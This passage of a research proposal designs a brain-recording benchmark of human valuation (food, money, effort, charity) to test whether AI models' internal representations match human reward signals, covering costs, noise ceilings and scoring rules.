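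Donoso expects adding EEG to a rating session to cost little, and fMRI to cost more and be less comfortable. But EEG mainly records activity in the cortex, so it is poorly suited to studying the striatum or midbrain. He recommends starting with existing models that predict brain activity, then collecting a small dedicated dataset, and expanding only if the early experiments work.

Marblestone and Payne similarly write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps of the brain's structure leave out the deep regions most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

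Little evidence so far shows that training on valuation signals works. Donoso cites a 2026 study that used EEG to bring an image-generation model's outputs closer to people's preferences. But Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an attempt to train language models on fMRI recordings of moral decisions that found no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. A benchmark is a safer first use of the shared recordings, since it would be informative even if training on them never helped.

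### Should an AI copy what people want?

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues raise the objection that an AI with human desires could be dangerous, because people start wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They reply that researchers can learn how human reward functions work without duplicating them, and could then keep the components that support cooperation and leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They add that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones, because direct competition for the same role can lead to conflict.

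One component to keep would be satiation, the decline in a reward's value as more of it is obtained. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. If each extra paperclip were worth less to the AI than the last, it would have less reason to go that far.

This argument is a good defence of collecting the data, since a motive can be measured without being copied. It is less convincing as a plan for building AI, because it assumes that good motives can be separated from bad ones. A desire for approval may lead to both cooperation and sycophancy. The same researchers concede that current methods may not identify the brain's reward functions uniquely.

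A model could score well on a valuation benchmark partly by matching human favouritism. The dataset should therefore include choices in which people often behave unfairly, such as dividing money between a friend and a stranger. Reporting scores on these choices separately would make it harder to mistake a close match with people for evidence that a model is safe.

### What to offer people

The dataset should cover choices about food, money and outcomes for other people, including rewards that require effort or come after a delay. Participants might choose between a snack and a dollar, between a dollar for themselves and three dollars for a charity, or between a small payment now and a larger one next week. The effort could be squeezing a hand grip.

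The dataset would need to cover several kinds of goods because they satisfy people differently. Water stops being rewarding once someone is no longer thirsty, while food and money satisfy people less completely. A model could also match brain responses to money just by using the amounts, and fail to match responses to other goods. The dataset would need separate problems about costs because, according to Donoso, the brain tracks effort in a different network from the one that tracks the value of goods.

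With 1,000 choice problems, designers could use 100 for each of the five kinds and 50 for each of the ten possible pairs of kinds. The paired problems would let researchers put different goods on a common scale, for example by measuring how much money a person would give up for a biscuit. Some problems should involve losses, to help separate value from salience.

Designers should also favour problems on which models make different predictions. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues found that vision models' scores on nine sets of brain recordings had hardly improved in six years, and suggest that the recordings may not distinguish between models well enough. In an example they give from language, a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English.

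Theories of valuation can also agree on most problems. In the gambling study by Williams and colleagues, two theories agreed on 87% of problems. At that rate, only 130 problems in a 1,000-problem dataset would distinguish them. If designers tested the theories on 4,000 candidate problems, they could expect about 520 disagreements and use 500 of them for half the dataset. The other half should be a random sample, because problems that separate today's models may not separate future ones.

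Value also has to vary independently of what is on the screen, so that removing the displayed numbers does not remove value too, as it can in the mixed gambles. Tokens with a changing exchange rate would help. Suppose that an offer is 2, 4, 6 or 8 tokens, that a coloured border shows whether each token is worth 10 or 40 cents, and that all eight combinations appear equally often:

| Source of variation in the offer's worth | Share of variance |
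|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 32% |
| Exchange rate | 57% |
| Multiplying the two | 11% |

An encoding model can predict the first 89% from an AI model that represents the number and the rate separately. Only an AI model that combines them can predict the rest. But this test fails if the brain represents money on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

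A stronger method is to change an option's value without changing its appearance. Participants could learn the values of a set of abstract symbols, then learn new values halfway through the experiment. If every symbol has a high value in half of its trials and a low value in the other half, its value can't be predicted from its appearance alone.

### Measuring value as it changes

Each problem should appear ten times so that researchers can estimate a noise ceiling. Participants' values change, so researchers should measure them again at every visit. Participants could bid for about 30 items in a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction before and after each scan, which would take no scanner time. Their choices in the scanner would provide a second estimate of their values.

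Participants should also report how hungry they are, what they last ate, how they slept and what mood they are in. They would arrive hungry for half of the visits and right after a meal for the other half. On some visits, they would eat one food until they wanted no more of it, which would help to distinguish a fall in the food's value from tiredness.

The choices also need real consequences. If experimenters carried out one choice in 20, selected at random, each person would experience 500 outcomes over 10,000 trials. At an average of $10 per outcome, this would cost about $5,000 per person, and each choice would have an expected value of 50 cents. Some outcomes, such as a sip of juice, should arrive during the scan. Researchers could then use the same recordings to test models of reward prediction errors, because the random selection would make the outcomes surprising.

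### Choosing, watching and pursuing a goal

Free choices reveal what options are worth to a participant, but brain activity during those choices also reflects confidence and button presses. Participants should therefore see each problem once more without having to choose. A computer could pick an option, and participants would sometimes receive it, so they would still have a reason to pay attention. A model that predicted brain activity in both conditions would be less likely to depend on how hard the decision was or which finger the person moved.

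The dataset should also include one task that takes many steps. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola recommend games that researchers have already tested on very large groups, because people will play them for long periods and the behavioural results provide a comparison. For valuation, the game's rewards should be the same goods that people choose between in the other task. If a player needs a key to open a door with a snack behind it, the key should be worth more to a hungry player than to one who has just eaten the same snack. The levels could use the corridors and junctions proposed in *Reason to Play*, so that many players face the same decision.

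Finally, a model can only go through the experiment as the participant did if the dataset includes the exact instructions, practice trials, images, choices, outcomes and timings, plus a record of meals. Tuckute and colleagues favour models that can make predictions directly from the original stimuli, so the dataset should supply the images as well as an official text version for language models. Without an official text version, two laboratories could describe the same offer differently and get different scores from the same model.

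Eye tracking would be a useful addition because it records which option a person looked at and for how long. Researchers could use it to check whether apparent value signals come from looking at one option more than the other.

### The scanner-time budget

At the pace of the mixed-gambles study (7.08 seconds per choice), 1,000 choice problems, each presented ten times, would take about 20 hours per person. Matching the 30,000 trials of the Natural Scenes Dataset would take about 59 hours, compared with 33 hours for that dataset's photograph trials.

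The other tasks add about 12 hours:

| Task | Amount | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| Free choices | 1,000 problems, 10 times each | 20 |
| Outcomes | 500, at 4 seconds each | 0.5 |
| Offers without a choice | 1,000 problems, once each | 2 |
| Multi-step game | n/a | 10 |
| Total | | about 32 |

*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) uses the published prices of scanning services to estimate typical hourly costs of $935 for a 3-tesla scanner, $1,093 for 7 tesla and $263 for EEG, with the caveat that prices vary widely between countries and institutions. At these rates, 32 hours would cost about $30,000 per person at 3 tesla and $35,000 at 7 tesla. Scanning sixteen people would take 512 hours, close to the 500-hour milestone, and cost about $480,000 at 3 tesla or $560,000 at 7 tesla. The outcomes would add $80,000, and staff,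 set-up time and structural scans would cost extra.

In Banville and colleagues' comparison, 7-tesla recordings were best for identifying which image a person had seen. The choice is less clear for valuation, because stronger magnets also worsen the distortion near the sinuses, where the orbitofrontal cortex lies. Designers should first test both stronger and weaker scanners on that region.

They could also divide the 20 hours of choices differently. Banville and colleagues found that averaging over more repeats brought diminishing returns. The same 10,000 trials could cover 250 problems shown ten times and 2,500 shown three times. That is nearly three times as many different problems for fitting encoding models as showing every problem ten times, and the 250 problems shown ten times would still give a ceiling.

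Choices are much cheaper to record than brain activity, but Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues see two situations in which brain data could justify its cost. The first is when it provides more information per dollar than behaviour. fMRI is unlikely to do so, since they cite an estimate that behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, while the best fMRI result in their survey is about 7. The second is when behaviour cannot reveal what researchers want to know. This may be true of valuation, since Williams and colleagues found differences between brain regions that people's choices could not show.

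Some neuroscientists think it is too early for such projects, even in vision and language. Tuckute and colleagues polled 35 audience members at a 2022 conference session, who tended to think the field needed more basic research before collecting data for building models. The session's speakers disagreed. A pilot with two people would cost about $60,000 in scanner time and show whether value signals in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex are strong enough to justify collecting the full dataset.

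### Few people or many, humans or animals

Banville and colleagues found that recording each person for longer steadily improved predictions of what that person had seen, while adding more people helped little. In the largest group they studied, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation by only 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

This evidence favours deep sampling, but it comes from vision studies in which everyone saw photographs of ordinary things. People differ much more in their preferences than in what they see in a photograph, and 16 people cannot show the full range. A second group of 100 people, each doing the 250 most-repeated problems once, could fill part of this gap. Scanning them at 3 tesla would take half an hour per person and cost about $46,000 in total. Thousands more could do the same problems online, which would show how typical the scanned participants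 were.

Precise recordings of dopamine cells will mostly have to come from animals, whose movements researchers can also measure well. For example, the mouse recordings that Andre and colleagues used include wheel position and video tracking of the animal's body, synchronised with the neural activity.

Animal experiments can also test whether a model is right about what a group of neurons contributes to value, which an encoding score can't do. Tuckute and colleagues describe genetic methods for switching selected neurons on or off, so researchers could silence the group and check whether the model predicts how the animal's choices change.

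A shared dataset could include choices about food, effort and delay for every species, and add money and social outcomes for people, since mice and monkeys cannot weigh up a charitable donation. If the aim is to compare AI models with human values, the human recordings should come first, with the animal recordings used to check signals that fMRI blurs together.

### Rules for scoring a model

The dataset's designers should publish the boundaries of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, orbitofrontal cortex, striatum and midbrain before anyone scores a model. Each region needs its own score, because an average across regions could hide a model's failure in one of them. The dataset should also include visual and motor cortex for comparison. Nobody should select voxels by their correlation with value in the recordings used to score models.

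**Nuisance models.** An AI model should get credit only for the share of variance (R²) that it adds to simpler explanations:

credit = R²(nuisance features and AI model) − R²(nuisance features)

The nuisance features should include the pixels on the screen, the displayed numbers, response time, button presses, eye and head movements, salience, confidence, and recent outcomes.

Removing these features can also remove some of the value signal, but the loss may be small. In the gambling study by Williams and colleagues, people responded faster when the two options differed more in value, with correlations of −0.17 to −0.20. Removing response time would therefore remove only about 3% to 4% of the variation in that difference. The benchmark should include scores from before and after removal to show how much each feature matters.

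**A ceiling for changing values.** To keep real changes in value from counting as noise, each problem could appear twice per visit, about half an hour apart, on five different visits. Researchers would then estimate the noise only from pairs within the same visit:

noise variance = average of (first response − second response)² / 2

Suppose a voxel's responses to a picture of a sandwich are 10 and 14 on a visit when the participant is hungry, and 2 and 6 after a meal. The two responses in each pair differ by 4, so the noise variance is 4² / 2 = 8. Calculating the variance across all four responses instead gives about 27, because it counts the effect of the meal as noise.

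This method still has weaknesses. It would count a value that changes within half an hour as noise, and people who remembered their first answer might respond more consistently than they otherwise would. The designers should therefore also publish the usual ceiling and report each model's score as a range.

**Held-out people and goods.** Developers could train and adjust their models on recordings from 12 participants, while the benchmark would reserve the recordings from the other four for testing. For each of those four, the platform would fit an encoding model to part of the data and test it on the rest, using the layer and settings the developer had chosen beforehand.

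The platform would fit the encoding model on food and money, then test it on a different good, such as donations to charity. This test is demanding because some brain regions that track value also respond to which reward a person expects. A low score would be hard to interpret, but a high score would be good evidence that the model and the brain share something more general than responses to particular goods.

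The platform would keep the test trials hidden and run submitted models on them, as Brain-Score does. Scoring requires a model's internal activity, so companies that don't want to hand over the model's weights would have to run the test on their own computers under supervision.

Keeping the data hidden would also help protect privacy. Donoso warns that brain recordings can contain information that people did not choose to reveal and might even be used to predict their actions. The valuation dataset would combine such recordings with a log of each person's meals, moods and attitudes to other people. Participants should be able to let their data be used for scoring on a secure platform without agreeing to a public download.

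### A high score without value

The score sheet below uses invented numbers to show why these rules matter. It covers the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the best possible correlation is 0.60 and the nuisance features alone reach 0.29. The last column is a check on the recordings that uses no AI model, only the values researchers calculated from each person's own choices and bids.

| | Model A | Model B | Person's own values |
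|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding score | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Share of the best possible correlation | 50% | 40% | 37% |
| Score together with nuisance features | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Explainable variance added to nuisance features | 3% | 11% | 9% |
| Score on a held-out good | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Score for changes after eating one food | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Model A would rank first on an ordinary leaderboard, with a correlation half as high as the best possible, but it explains little variance beyond the nuisance features. It adds 0.31² − 0.29² = 0.012, which is 3% of the explainable variance of 0.36. Model B adds 0.35² − 0.29² = 0.038, or 11%.

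Model A could get its high score by recognising pictures and reading amounts. People often prefer certain kinds of food and usually prefer more money to less, so both kinds of information help to predict value-related activity. They stop helping when the good is new, and they cannot explain why the response to a picture of chocolate falls after the person has eaten chocolate, because the picture has not changed.

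The person's own values have the lowest encoding score of the three, although they measure value most directly. This can happen because they contain no information about pictures, movements or attention, which also affect the region's activity. If adding these values to the nuisance features did not improve the encoding score, the recordings would be too noisy, or the region too weakly related to value, to test any AI model.

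Model B does much better on the tests that matter, but it could still pass the last one because of repetition. Its input includes a record of the meal, so the word "chocolate" has just appeared many times, which might itself change the model's activity. The designers could check this by adding visits on which participants see and read about chocolate just as often but don't eat any. If Model B predicts the same fall in brain activity on those visits, its predictions reflect how often chocolate has come up rather than how much the person still wants it.
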